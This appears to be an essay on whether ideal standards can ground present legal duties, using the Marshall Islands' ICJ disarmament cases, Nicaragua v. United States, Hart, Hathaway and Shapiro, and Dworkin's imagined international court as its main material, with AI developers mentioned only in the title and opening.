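# Whether ideal standards of legal obligation can ground present duties of states and AI developers

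## Legal duties when no court can compel

International law governs dealings between states, but no world legislature makes it and no police force enforces it. To work out what it requires, lawyers and philosophers sometimes reason from an ideal standard, a rule that would be right if an effective, enforced regime were in place. They have reasoned this way about nuclear disarmament, later about climate change, and most recently about limits on the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The regime is missing or incomplete in all three fields, so it is an open question whether a standard designed for it can place any duty on a state or company now.

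Israel has never joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement whose Article VI commits its parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, the Pacific state where the United States tested nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, nevertheless accused Israel of breaching a duty to negotiate, and made similar accusations against the eight other nuclear-armed states. As the International Court of Justice (2014) reported in *The Republic of the Marshall Islands files Applications against nine States*, the Marshall Islands argued that the obligations in Article VI "exist separately under customary international law" and so apply to all states, including those that have not joined the treaty.

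Israel, China, France, North Korea, Russia and the United States had not accepted the Court's authority to hear the Marshall Islands' claim, so the Court could only forward the application to the six governments and wait for their consent. Two years later, the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy (2016) reported in *The Marshall Islands' Nuclear Zero Cases in the International Court of Justice* that none of the six had agreed and that China had written to decline. The committee had members on the Marshall Islands' legal team, so it is a partisan source, but there is little reason to doubt it on this point. The Marshall Islands had told Israel that it was under a legal duty, but had no way to get a judge to rule on the matter.

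### Where such a duty could come from

To identify the sources of international law, lawyers usually start with Article 38 of the *1945 Statute of the International Court of Justice* (Centre for International Law, 1945). It directs the Court's judges to apply treaties, international custom and "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations", with earlier judgments and the writings of leading scholars as secondary aids. The article addresses only that court, but others have adopted its list. For his 2011 lecture *A New Philosophy for International Law*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin looked through a number of textbooks and found that they all cited this article to explain where international law comes from.

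A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the NPT places no duty on Israel, which has not joined. It is harder to tell whether custom does. The Peace Palace Library's guide to legal research gives the standard test for custom. The objective element is that states generally behave in a certain way, and the subjective element, called *opinio juris*, is that they do so because they accept the behaviour as law. The subjective element distinguishes law from habit. Governments everywhere receive visiting presidents with military honours without thinking the law requires it, but they do think the law requires them not to arrest one another's ambassadors.

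Customary international law can bind a state that never signed a treaty. A customary rule does not require unanimous practice, and existing rules bind new states. Under the persistent objector rule, a state is exempt if it objects openly and consistently while a customary rule is forming. Consent theorists, who hold that international law binds a state only so far as it has agreed to be bound, rely on this exemption because it lets them read a state's silence as agreement.

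According to the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, the case for a customary duty to negotiate disarmament rested mainly on the NPT's very wide membership and decades of United Nations resolutions. The Marshall Islands could also cite a 1996 advisory opinion in which the Court unanimously concluded that there "exists an obligation" to pursue such negotiations and bring them to a conclusion. This evidence is respectable but weaker than it looks. A state that negotiates because a treaty requires it to has not shown that it thinks states outside the treaty must negotiate too. In 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, the Court held that the practice of states whose interests a rule specially affects carries particular weight. Here those are presumably the states with nuclear weapons, which have kept them. Advisory opinions are also not binding, and the 1996 opinion's sentence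 about the obligation does not specify who bears it.

A small class of rules, known as *jus cogens* or peremptory norms, ranks above ordinary custom. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation. A treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void, and a state cannot exempt itself by persistently objecting. The bans on genocide, slavery, torture and aggression are the usual examples. No party to the Marshall Islands litigation needed to argue that the duty to negotiate disarmament was peremptory, and doing so would not have changed the Court's powers. In 2006, the Court held in the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Rwanda that a rule's peremptory character did not give it jurisdiction over a state that had not consented, so even the gravest duties in international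 law can bind a state when no court can rule on them.

### How states agree to be sued

All 193 members of the United Nations are parties to the Court's Statute. This makes them eligible to appear before the Court, but each state must separately consent before it can hear a dispute involving them. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, describes the four ways to consent. Two states can refer an existing dispute together. A state can agree after another state has filed a case against it, as the Marshall Islands hoped Israel would. States can join a treaty with a clause that sends disputes about the treaty to the Court. Or a state can make a general declaration in advance under Article 36(2) of the Statute, the optional clause.

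The optional clause is the closest the world has come to compulsory jurisdiction, a court's power to hear a case against a party that has not agreed to that case. It was a compromise between governments that wanted compulsory jurisdiction for all and governments that wanted none. A state deposits a declaration with the UN Secretary-General accepting the Court's authority over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. Either state can then sue the other without further consent. India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom had made such declarations, so the Marshall Islands could open cases against those three without their further consent.

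The Marshall Islands lost all its cases in October 2016 without a ruling on disarmament. The Court found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because it had not shown that the respondents were "aware, or could not have been unaware", that it opposed their conduct. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the President broke the tie. *Nuclear Weapons and the Court* (2017) treats the Court's reasoning as a new pretext for avoiding the subject of disarmament.

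Seventy-five states now accept the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction under the optional clause, including Iceland, which joined in February 2026 (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*). That is still under 40 per cent of the UN's membership, and the count overstates the Court's reach because a declaration can carry exceptions. Penny found at least one substantive reservation in 58 of the 74 declarations in force before Iceland's. Canada's reservations exclude, among other things, disputes with other Commonwealth members and disputes over its policing of certain Atlantic fisheries. Reservations also limit the state that makes them, so a state that excludes fishing disputes cannot use the clause to bring a fishing case against another state.

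In June 2023 Iran deposited a declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice only on questions of state immunity, and the next day it sued Canada over state immunity. Two months later Canada amended its own declaration to require six months' written warning of any claim. It had already reserved the right to withdraw or amend its declaration with immediate effect, so it can now respond to a warning by removing the Court's jurisdiction before the case can start. Penny concludes that Canada now appears to control whether anyone can ever sue it by this route. The United Kingdom, the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration, adopted similar terms in 2017.

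When a court declines jurisdiction, it leaves undecided whether the state acted legally. In 1995 Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued, Canada invoked its fisheries reservation, and the Court declined to hear the case. The judges remarked, in a passage Penny quotes, that states sometimes make reservations "precisely because they feel vulnerable about the legality of their position". A government would have little reason to feel vulnerable if international law bound it only where a court could hear the case. Whether Canada broke international law remains controversial.

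### What happened after Nicaragua won

Sometimes the Court has jurisdiction and the losing state ignores it. In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its harbours and for arming and training the Contras, the rebels fighting its government. The United States had accepted the optional clause in 1946, but three days before Nicaragua filed, with the suit evidently on its way, it announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The 1946 declaration had promised six months' notice of termination, and the Court held the United States to that promise. (Canada's declaration contains no such promise.) The United States withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985 and ended its acceptance of the optional clause altogether later that year.

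The judges proceeded, as Article 53 of the Statute allows when a party does not appear, provided they satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is sound. An American reservation kept them from applying multilateral treaties, including the UN Charter, so they decided the case largely on customary law. In June 1986 they ruled that the United States had broken its customary duties not to use force against another state, intervene in its affairs or violate its sovereignty, and that it owed reparations. The Marshall Islands would later need the same argument, that a duty found in a treaty can also exist outside it.

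The United States paid nothing. The UN Charter lets a winning party go to the Security Council if the loser does not comply with a judgment. Nicaragua did so, but the United States vetoed the resulting resolution. After a change of government, Nicaragua dropped its compensation claim in 1991, before the Court had set an amount.

In Nicaragua v. United States, the American government argued its case on jurisdiction in legal terms and justified its conduct as the collective self-defence of El Salvador. That legal excuse makes sense only for someone who accepts that there is a rule to be excused from. This counts against the sceptical view that the rules were never law in any meaningful sense because the strongest party could lose and carry on regardless. But the case also shows that adding a court with jurisdiction does not add enforcement. Supporters of a worldwide regime have to supply both,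 and enforcement is much harder to get.

### Whether a duty needs force behind it

John Austin, the English jurist who gave the sceptical view its classic form in 1832, would have found Israel's case easy. For Austin, a law is a general command, meaning that someone expresses a wish and is willing and able to carry out a threat to harm those who disregard it. Law properly so called comes from a sovereign, a person or body whom most of a society habitually obeys and who habitually obeys nobody else. The world has no sovereign, so on this view what people call international law is "positive morality", opinions about how states should behave, which governments respect because they fear provoking general hostility.

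In *Is Coercion Necessary for Law?*, Raponi distinguishes Austin's position from that of the realists in international relations, who think that states have no obligations of any kind and keep agreements only when it suits them. An Austinian can accept that Israel ought to negotiate, but objects to calling that obligation "legal".

Most legal philosophers think H.L.A. Hart refuted Austin's command theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart argued that much of domestic law does not fit the theory either. Legislators pass statutes that apply to themselves, and nobody can command himself. Courts enforce customs that no one commanded. Constitutions limit even the highest authority, so a country such as the United States has a legal system but no sovereign in Austin's sense. Hart also argued that threats alone do not create obligations. A gunman can force someone to hand over a wallet, but the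 victim has no obligation to do so. On Hart's account, people have a legal obligation when a social rule applies to them and those who live under the rule treat it as a reason for acting and for criticising those who break it.

Governments treat international rules this way at least much of the time. Hart added that organised sanctions suit individuals better than states. Individuals are roughly equal in strength, so the many can restrain the few without much difficulty, but an attempt to punish a powerful state may start a war. He thought international law lacked a rule of recognition, the shared test officials in a developed legal system use to tell what counts as law, but he was content to count it as law of a simpler kind. Dworkin found this surprising, given Hart's own definition, and thought it answered a sociologist's question about classification rather than the lawyer's question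 of what international law requires.

Raponi acknowledges a gap in Hart's reply. His argument that sanctions are not what makes a rule law does not show that law can do without them. For that stronger claim she turns to Joseph Raz, who argued that even beings with no inclination to disobey would need common rules, and authorities to settle what the rules were. If Raz is right, courts are more central to law than police are. That still leaves some difficulty for international law, which is short of both.

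In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) concede for the sake of argument that law must be enforced. But they argue that the sceptic wrongly assumes a legal system must enforce its rules through its own officials and by physical force. Many past legal systems did without either. Medieval Iceland had courts but no police, and left it to private persons to act against those the courts had outlawed. The medieval church excommunicated offenders. Hathaway and Shapiro call the technique outcasting, which means denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership.

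Their main modern example is the World Trade Organization (WTO). When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel hears the complaint, and the losing side can appeal. If the loser still refuses to change its ways, the WTO authorises the injured state to raise tariffs against it. The WTO has no officials who could collect a fine. It acts as a gatekeeper, and the injured state's own customs service does the rest. (This is the design as Hathaway and Shapiro described it in 2011. Since the end of 2019 the appeals body has had too few members to sit, because the United States blocked new appointments, and a loser can stall a case by appealing to a bench that is empty.)

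This works as a reply to Austin, because exclusion from trade is an "evil" by any standard, and governments change their policies to avoid it. But Hathaway and Shapiro list three limits: outcasting works only where there are cooperative benefits to withhold, it favours the powerful over the weak, and it is nonviolent, so it cannot physically stop anybody. All three apply to nuclear weapons. From 1992 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed not to supply states that kept part of their nuclear industry closed to international inspectors, which shut out India, Israel and Pakistan. None of the three gave up its weapons. Exclusion was a burden while it lasted, but in 2008 the exporters made an exception for India, which had the most to offer them as a large market and a useful partner.

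A duty can be legal, then, without police to enforce it, and probably without any court able to hear the case. Hart's argument does not settle the separate question of whether enforcement changes what a duty can fairly demand. A rule that is reasonable when everyone must obey it may be foolish or even dangerous to follow alone.

### Companies

The owner of the Spanish trawler could not be a party to the case in The Hague, because Article 34 of the Statute allows only states to be parties before the Court. Spain brought the claim against Canada in its own name. The owner could seek a remedy for itself only in the Canadian courts, under Canadian law.

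Treaties generally place duties on states, so a treaty meant to change what private firms do usually requires each party to pass a law that binds those firms. For example, a chemical company that makes a banned refrigerant breaks a national law, but only its government could breach the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty protecting the ozone layer. If the government never joined the treaty, or joined but never passed the required law, the company may have broken no law.

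There are limited exceptions. Investment treaties let companies bring claims against states before arbitrators, and international criminal courts try individuals, including executives, although the International Criminal Court has no power over companies as such. For most purposes, though, a company's position is nearly the reverse of a state's. Courts and police can usually enforce the law that applies to a company, but that law stops at the border, and a company can often choose which country to operate in.

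### Four things an ideal standard might do

Returning to Israel, suppose the right rule for a world with reliable inspectors and effective sanctions is that no state may keep nuclear weapons. That rule is an ideal standard, since it assumes inspectors and sanctions that do not exist. It might still do at least four things.

1. Show what the law already is. Dworkin took this route, asking what an imagined court with power over every state could rightly enforce. If the argument works, Israel may have a legal duty today that no existing court can declare.

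2. Create a duty to comply, that is, a duty to act now as the ideal standard says. Israel would have to disarm even if its rivals did not. The duty might be moral and not legal, and it might be only a pro tanto duty, a real duty that stronger considerations can outweigh.

3. Create a duty to help build the regime in which the standard would be enforced. Israel could keep its weapons for the time being, but it would have to negotiate, support inspection and refrain from obstructing a treaty.

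4. Only measure how far the world falls short. The standard would tell us that a world with nine nuclear-armed states is worse than it should be, and leave open whether any of the nine must do anything about it.

People who argue about disarmament easily confuse a duty to disarm alone with a duty to help build a system for disarming together. The Marshall Islands' case shows the difference because its claim was so specific. Article VI of the NPT requires negotiations towards disarmament "under strict and effective international control", but does not require any state to disarm alone. The Marshall Islands likewise asked the Court to order the respondents to pursue negotiations within a year, starting them if necessary. In substance, this was a duty to help build such a system. The Marshall Islands argued that the duty was already law, based on treaty, practice and resolutions, and its argument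 did not need an ideal standard.

One can also accept a duty to work toward an ideal standard while denying that the standard shows anything about existing law. Lefkowitz (2024) comes close to this view in *A new philosophy for international legal skepticism?*. He argues that the international system may well fail Dworkin's own demanding test for what makes a system of government legal. If so, a rule of so-called international law would give no moral justification, even a pro tanto one, merely by being such a rule. Lefkowitz thinks officials should still reason strategically, limiting the worst evils that the present system allows and working for reforms that might one day make it law. He accepts that this could sometimes mean telling noble lies about what the "law" is.

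## Dworkin's argument from state consent to an imagined court

Ronald Dworkin wrote mostly about the law of individual countries, above all the United States, and turned to international law only at the end of his career. In a lecture on 21 November 2011, when the University of Buenos Aires gave him an honorary degree, he sketched a theory of why international law binds states. He died in February 2013 while revising a longer article with the same title as the lecture, *A New Philosophy for International Law*. Liam Murphy and Samuel Scheffler helped the editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* finish the article, and the journal published it that April.

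The lecture and the article reach the same conclusion through somewhat different arguments. In Buenos Aires, Dworkin mentioned the familiar objections to the consent theory but set them aside, relying on the charge that the theory is circular. He introduced the imagined court in a few sentences. In the article, he also pressed the familiar objections, added a point about peremptory norms, and carefully explained what the court is for. Where the two differ, the article is the better guide to what he thought, although he died before approving its final wording.

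### The case against consent

Dworkin believed that most international lawyers held the consent theory, and he could see its appeal. It explains how a sovereign state can be subject to law: the state uses its sovereignty to bind itself. It also makes what the law is a question of history. That suits legal positivists, who hold that whether a law exists depends on social facts, such as who enacted or accepted it, and not on its moral merit.

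Lawyers who hold the theory treat Article 38 of the International Court of Justice's Statute as a list of the ways states consent. Dworkin complained that the list omits much of what a judge would need to know. It does not rank treaties against custom, specify how many states must accept a practice before it binds the rest, or define which nations count as "civilized".

Consent is also a poor guide to what a treaty means. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop atrocities in Kosovo, without the Security Council's authorisation. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". Dworkin conceded that the most natural reading makes any bombing a violation, but some prominent lawyers disagree. If the law is whatever states agreed to, an interpreter has to ask what they thought they were agreeing to. Dworkin doubted that the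 governments that joined the UN in 1945 or later shared any view on humanitarian intervention, and he could not see whose opinion within each government would count as the state's.

Consent theorists have a partial answer, because states also agreed to a rule for interpreting treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, but interpreters must still decide what the purpose was. They also have a practical reason to stay close to what governments thought they were signing, which Chilton (2013) raises against Dworkin in *A Reply to Dworkin's New Theory of International Law*. States negotiate with one another repeatedly, and those held to more than they agreed to will resist even weak language in the next treaty.

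Peremptory norms are a harder problem for the theory. South Africa's apartheid governments rejected the ban on systematic racial discrimination, but international lawyers generally hold that it bound South Africa anyway. The Vienna Convention keeps the language of consent by defining peremptory norms as those accepted by the community of states as a whole, but a community can accept a norm that one of its members rejects. Dworkin understood why lawyers consider that member bound, because international law could hardly restrain dangerous states if each of them could opt out. He objected that they have then given up consent as the foundation of international law.

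In both texts Dworkin put more weight on the charge of circularity, which arises from *opinio juris*, the requirement that states accept a customary practice as law. Suppose a foreign minister asks her legal adviser whether the ban on arresting ambassadors is law or mere courtesy. On the consent theory, the adviser has to find out whether their country accepts the ban as law. But the minister is asking in order to decide whether to accept it as law, so the answer depends on the decision she is trying to make. The adviser could look at what other countries accept, but their ministers face the same question, and somebody has to answer it on some other ground. Dworkin considered whether custom is simply a convention that each state follows because the others do. But people are free to abandon many conventions, so the adviser would still need to know which ones create obligations.

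A consent theorist can make this account less circular. When a practice begins, it may be enough that states want everyone to treat it as law from now on, and show this by what they do and what they protest about. They need not believe that it is already law. Custom then looks like an unwritten treaty, which raises Dworkin's question about treaties.

Dworkin argued that a state's promise, the usual explanation for why treaties bind, does not explain why a treaty should bind people whose leaders signed it generations ago, under a constitution that no longer exists. The burden falls on living people, and he thought the fiction of a continuing national person was too weak to justify it. Contract law does not justify it either, since a contract binds only its parties. Nor does a constitutional clause that makes treaties binding at home, because a country that can adopt such a clause can repeal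 it. International lawyers cite the maxim *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept", but as Dworkin told his audience in Buenos Aires, citing it repeats that treaties create obligations without explaining why they do. Adding that states consented to the maxim when they signed would be circular.

Even when one living person makes a promise, we need to explain why it binds them. Dworkin asked how anyone could change their moral situation just by speaking "a runic phrase". Philosophers usually answer by appealing to some further principle that applies whether or not anyone has agreed to it, for instance that it is wrong to invite others to rely on you and then let them down. Dworkin concluded that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a government's power legitimate. He looked instead to what he called associative obligations, which people such as family members or fellow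 citizens owe one another because of their relationship, even if they didn't choose it.

### How much of the consent theory survives

Chilton finds Dworkin's case against consent persuasive but rejects the theory Dworkin offers in place of consent. The case is more persuasive for custom than for treaties. Even if promises bind because people rely on them, a person must still make a promise to be bound on that basis. Similarly, consent can be necessary for treaty duties even if something else explains why it creates them. The NPT, for example, places no duty on Israel, which never joined it.

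Dworkin also assumed that one explanation should cover every source of international law. Treaties may instead bind in roughly the way promises do, while custom binds more in the way a legitimate authority's directives do. Having separate explanations does not answer his worry about later generations, but that worry applies equally to public debts and old constitutions, and few people conclude that those are not binding.

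In *Sovereign States and their International Institutional Order* (Besson 2020), the international lawyer Samantha Besson agrees with Dworkin that international law can be valid and legitimate without states' consent. But she thinks he failed to see how much treaties and custom still depend on consent in practice. She also suggests that a democratic state's consent may qualify the legitimacy of international law without being its ground. Presumably she thinks that people who govern themselves through an elected government have some complaint against a rule that their government never accepted.

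Critics have also replied that few international lawyers hold the theory Dworkin attacked. Many of them do talk about consent when asked about foundations, but they also hold that existing custom binds new states and that peremptory norms bind persistent objectors. Prosper Weil, a French jurist and perhaps the ablest recent defender of the consent theory, was already deploring his profession's drift away from it in his best-known article on the subject, published in 1983. One of Dworkin's examples is also doubtful. He cited an earlier essay by Besson as a consent theory, but Michael Green points out in a review of Dworkin's article for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, that she had presented consent as only one possible source of international law.

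Michael Green thinks Dworkin's argument can survive this if it is broadened to target any theory on which international law binds a state through some act of self-limitation by that state. But positivists can instead hold that international law rests on a consensus among states in general, which is a social fact and does not require any particular state's agreement. Dworkin would ask why other states' consensus should oblige a state that dissents. A positivist can answer that this question is about whether the law deserves obedience, and that we can find out what the law is without settling it.

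So refuting the consent theory is not enough to establish Dworkin's own theory. He also needs the claim that nobody can work out what the law is without asking what would justify enforcing it.

### The argument in five premises

Dworkin did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A claim about what the law is says which rights and duties a coercive institution, such as a court, may properly enforce on demand.
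2. No such institution exists for states.
3. To find out what international law is, we should therefore ask what such an institution could rightly enforce if it existed.
4. The answer depends on what makes states, and the international order they share, legitimate.
5. The rights and duties that this answer identifies are the law that binds states now.

Premise 1 comes from Dworkin's general theory of law. Premise 2 describes the situation that left the Marshall Islands without a judge in six of its nine cases. Hardly anyone disputes this premise, although some regional courts have compulsory jurisdiction over their members. In premises 3 to 5, Dworkin tries to extend his general theory to states.

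### Law as interpretation and as a branch of morality

In *Law's Empire* (1986), Dworkin started from the fact that lawyers who have read the same statutes and cases still disagree about what the law is. One of his favourite examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which a New York court decided in 1889 whether a man who had poisoned his grandfather could inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers. The majority still refused him the inheritance, on the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong, while a dissenting judge thought the court had to apply the statute as it stood.

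Dworkin took such cases to show that law is an interpretive concept. People share the concept of a triangle because they use the same test for it, whether a figure has three sides. They share an interpretive concept when they agree that something important depends on it but argue about what the test should be. In law, the use of force depends on it, because a claim of law is a claim about when past political decisions justify a government in coercing someone. He argued that a judge should decide a hard case by looking for the principles that fit those past decisions and show them in their best moral light.

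Michael Green explains that this theory had little room for international law because the judge's principles had to fit the practices of a particular community. Communities with different enough practices would therefore have fundamentally different law. A country could escape an international rule if its practices did not support the rule even on their best moral interpretation.

In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), Dworkin gave up the view that law and morality are two separate systems of norms whose connections philosophers have to work out. He argued that there is no neutral standpoint for working them out. A lawyer who looks for the answer in statutes and judgments first needs to know whether morality affects how to read them, and if she asks instead which answer would be morally better, she has already assumed that the law depends on moral considerations. Dworkin proposed a single system,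 in which law is a branch of political morality. On this view, legal rights are political rights of a special kind, "properly enforceable on demand through adjudicative and coercive institutions" (quoted in Dyzenhaus, *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, 2022).

Michael Green reads this later view as holding that a community's practices make general moral duties more specific, and that the same body of morality can contain legal duties for every community at once. In *Reexaminando a filosofia do direito internacional de Ronald Dworkin*, Bustamante (2017) defends Dworkin's theory of international law and agrees that it rests on the one-system picture.

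Scholars disagree about how much Dworkin had changed his mind. Waldron (2013), in *Jurisprudence for Hedgehogs*, considers Dworkin's claim that law is a branch of morality much bolder than his earlier claim that moral facts help make statements of law true. Dworkin thought of the later book as a supplement to the earlier one, and Hershovitz and Schaus argue in *Dworkin in His Best Light* (2024) that he was right. This disagreement matters less for international law than whether the one-system picture is true.

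Zipursky (2019), in *Jurisprudence in Justice for Hedgehogs*, doubts Dworkin's argument that law and morality form one system. He says the lack of a neutral standpoint would show only that people who believe in two systems cannot say how the two are related, a question many judges and philosophers already regard as intractable. He also denies that lawyers need a theory of how to read legal materials before they can recognise law, just as people can recognise a butterfly without a theory of butterflies. That seems right for easy cases, but it helps less with Kosovo, where lawyers disagree about the law even though they all have the same text.

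Wicked legal systems are a harder case for premise 1. Dyzenhaus recounts that in 1984 a South African law professor who accepted Dworkin's theory urged the country's liberal judges to resign. The professor thought that the best theory of apartheid law was white supremacy, and that any judge who stayed on would have a legal duty to apply it. Dworkin eventually replied that it hardly matters whether we call such rules law, because judges should not enforce them either way.

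Zipursky finds a more specific concession in Dworkin's treatment of the American laws that required the return of escaped slaves. Dworkin came to think there was a powerful argument that these were law, and a more powerful one that judges should still have refused to apply them. If that is his view, "properly enforceable" in premise 1 must mean that past decisions give a court some reason to enforce the right, which other reasons can outweigh. Any duty that the five premises yield for states would then also be pro tanto.

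Some readers will also object that premise 1 ties law too closely to force, since international law uses so little of it. Lefkowitz, otherwise a critic of the theory, suggests that Dworkin could count the outcasting that Hathaway and Shapiro describe as enforcement. This change does not weaken the argument, because the imagined court could order a state's exclusion from trade, and Dworkin would still have to say when it could rightly do so.

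### Why Dworkin needed the court

A theory that treats law as a branch of morality must distinguish legal obligations from other moral ones. Crummey notes in *One-System Integrity and the Legal Domain of Morality* that, according to critics, such theories fail to explain why some plainly legal obligations are legal, and count as legal some moral obligations that plainly are not.

Within a country, Dworkin defined law as what a court may enforce without any further political decision. A retired American has a legal right to the pension that Congress has enacted. She may have a moral right to a larger one, but no court may award it until Congress acts. This definition keeps what the law is distinct from what it ought to be, even though it takes a moral argument to explain why courts should enforce past legislation and leave improvements to the legislature.

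This way of drawing the line depends on courts and legislatures having different jobs, and the world has only rudimentary versions of both. Without some substitute, Dworkin's theory would risk turning every moral duty of states into a legal one. Suppose rich states ought to give far more foreign aid than they do. If international law is just part of what morality requires of states, that duty already seems to be a legal one.

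Premise 3 supplies the substitute. In the article, Dworkin asks the reader to imagine an international court that has jurisdiction over every nation, is reasonably easy for parties to bring cases before, and has effective sanctions to back its rulings. He admitted that this was "fantasy upon fantasy", but it lets him ask about states the question he asked about Americans. In the lecture, he asked what the court could properly enforce at the demand of a single party, without further international agreement or legislation. It could quite possibly order a state to release an ambassador, but it could not order rich states to double their aid, because a legislature would first have to fix the total and divide it among the donors.

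Dworkin supports the restriction by arguing that special standards of legitimacy and fairness apply to a court with compulsory jurisdiction and sanctions, because it can force its judgments on people. He writes that such a court has no right to enforce "general standards of comity, decency, or wisdom". A state may behave shabbily or foolishly without giving any other state a claim that a judge should uphold.

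The line is harder to draw for states than within a country. An American judge starts from the constitution, statutes and earlier judgments, whose authority nobody in the courtroom questions. The imagined court has no constitution of its own, so Dworkin has to ask which tests it should adopt before asking how they apply. The outcome therefore depends more on moral theory. Alexander Green, in *Legal Interpretivism Beyond The State*, thinks an interpretive theory of international law is viable but that Dworkin did not produce one. He regards Dworkin's version as a reformer's argument from first principles that fails as an interpretation of the existing legal system.

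Thomas Franck, a colleague of Dworkin's at New York University, had called the Kosovo intervention illegal but morally required, a kind of international civil disobedience. Dworkin told his Buenos Aires audience that this idea was dangerous while international law was still struggling to establish itself. On Dworkin's method, a lawyer already takes moral considerations into account when deciding what Article 2(4) prohibits, so a lawyer who finds the intervention lawful has not overridden the law. Franck's description does have the advantage of making clear to a government that it is breaking a rule.

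### From legitimacy to present law

Premise 4 follows fairly naturally once the question is about a court. What a court may rightly enforce depends on what justifies using force on people who may not have agreed to it, which Dworkin treats as a question of legitimacy. In the lecture he listed three conditions for a legitimate government. It must have come to power properly. It must rule democratically, in some proper sense, and respect human rights. And the international system that assigns it a territory and protects it there must itself be legitimate. The third condition makes the system's faults every government's concern, and from it Dworkin derives the duty to mitigate and the principle of salience, which supply most of the content of his theory. Michael Green complains that the article does not justify a crucial premise here, a government's "standing duty to improve its own legitimacy".

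Dworkin's exercise also covers the legitimacy of the imagined court itself. He allowed that there might be sound reasons why no such court should exist, but he thought the court would be right to uphold its own authority.

The disputed step is the one to premise 5. Even if Dworkin is right about everything the imagined court could enforce, he still has to get from a world with that court to premise 5, which is about a world without it. He clearly meant to take this step. He called the court a "scheme for identifying international law", and he wanted to use the results against existing governments. The Bush administration had repeatedly claimed that international law permitted its treatment of terrorist suspects, and Dworkin hoped that a better theory would show that such claims were wrong. The theory could do so only if it identified the law that applied to the administration at the time.

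Whether Dworkin was entitled to the step to premise 5 depends largely on how one reads premise 1. "Properly enforceable" could mean enforceable by the institutions a community has, or by institutions it would be right for the community to have. The step needs the second, wider reading. But when Dworkin set out his theory for a single country, he spoke of rights that people can demand "its coercive institutions" enforce, which suggests existing ones. His American examples cannot settle which reading is correct, because in a country with working courts both cover much the same rights. The choice matters much more for international law, which may amount to no more than bodies such as the WTO can now enforce if only existing institutions count, but could reach much further if suitable imaginary ones count too.

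## The duty to improve the international order and the principle of salience

If the Marshall Islands could have taken Israel before the imagined court, the judges would have needed a way to choose which rules to enforce against a state that had never agreed to them. They could not enforce everything that would make the world better, since many improvements, such as more foreign aid, have to wait for a legislature. Dworkin offered two principles for making the choice. Under the duty to mitigate, each state must reduce the defects of the system of separate sovereign states. Under the principle of salience, states should join a practice that many others have adopted if wider adoption would improve legitimacy.

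With these principles the court could enforce much existing law against every state. The article lists several treaties as law for all states, including those that never joined: the UN Charter, the Geneva Conventions on the treatment of people in war, the conventions on genocide, and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. It treats some other treaties differently. As Besson notes, Dworkin thought of the European Union and the WTO as clubs, whose procedures make sense only among their members. The court could not make a state outside the WTO accept a WTO ruling on its tariffs, though it could order any state to stop murdering prisoners of war.

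### Why a state's own legitimacy is at stake

Dworkin argued that a government's legitimacy depends partly on the legitimacy of the international system that protects its territory. In his lecture he called borders historical accidents that depend on "where rivers run and who slept in which King's bed". The rules protecting those borders are part of what each government imposes on its own citizens. If a government starts to murder a minority, the rule against foreign interference keeps other states from helping the victims. Every government benefits from that rule, so a government that cares whether it is entitled to govern must also care whether the rule is defensible, and do what it can to improve it.

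Dworkin told his audience that the system had "at least four grave defects", though he named only three. States can terrorise their own citizens. Outsiders may not come to the rescue. And states cannot easily coordinate on problems such as bank regulation and climate change, where each does best by holding back while the others act. Svantesson, in *A Reply to a Reply*, a defence of Dworkin against Chilton, quotes a fuller list from the article, which gives international law four aims:

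- to protect political communities from attack by outsiders;
- to protect citizens from barbarism at home;
- to help states coordinate when coordination is essential;
- to give people across the world some part in their own governance.

Michael Green, writing in Jotwell, found the last step of this argument unjustified, the step from caring about legitimacy to a standing duty to improve it. A partial justification is that legitimacy comes in degrees, and a government that demands obedience owes the people it coerces some effort to deserve that obedience. A government elected from badly unequal constituencies may still be legitimate, but its claim to legitimacy is weaker if it could redraw them and doesn't try. It is harder to explain why the duty never lapses, even for a government that is already legitimate enough.

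Other critics think Dworkin gave the wrong reason for helping foreigners. A massacre in a neighbouring country seems to call for action because people are dying there, whether or not it affects any government's right to rule its own citizens. Bustamante discusses two versions of this objection in *Reexaminando a filosofia do direito internacional de Ronald Dworkin*. Thomas Christiano argues that international law should bind states independently of what they owe their own citizens, and Eric Scarffe describes the duty to mitigate as an uncharacteristic concession to political realism. Bustamante replies that states owe the duty to strangers as well as to citizens.

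Besson replies more fully by dividing the duty to mitigate into two parts. A state must improve its own legitimacy, and it must also improve the international order, because that order gives every state its title to govern. The order, in turn, is legitimate largely to the extent that its member states represent their people and respect their rights. A country with a good human rights record joins a human rights treaty partly to protect foreigners from their governments. It also joins because its own standards may slip one day, and a minimum shared with other states will then help protect its own citizens. On this view, the critics are wrong to make Dworkin choose between foreigners and a state's own citizens.

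Besson's reading works best for rules that any state might one day need. It is less convincing for one-way duties, such as a duty of rich countries to relieve poverty elsewhere. For these, she appeals to citizens' moral reasons to help strangers, which their government can act on for them. This is plausible, but she comes close to admitting that the strangers' needs are what matters.

She also values sovereignty more than Dworkin did. People have usually secured equal treatment as members of some state, so she thinks sovereignty needs "pruning rather than mitigating". She would want an imagined court to leave states some leeway in how they carry out their duties.

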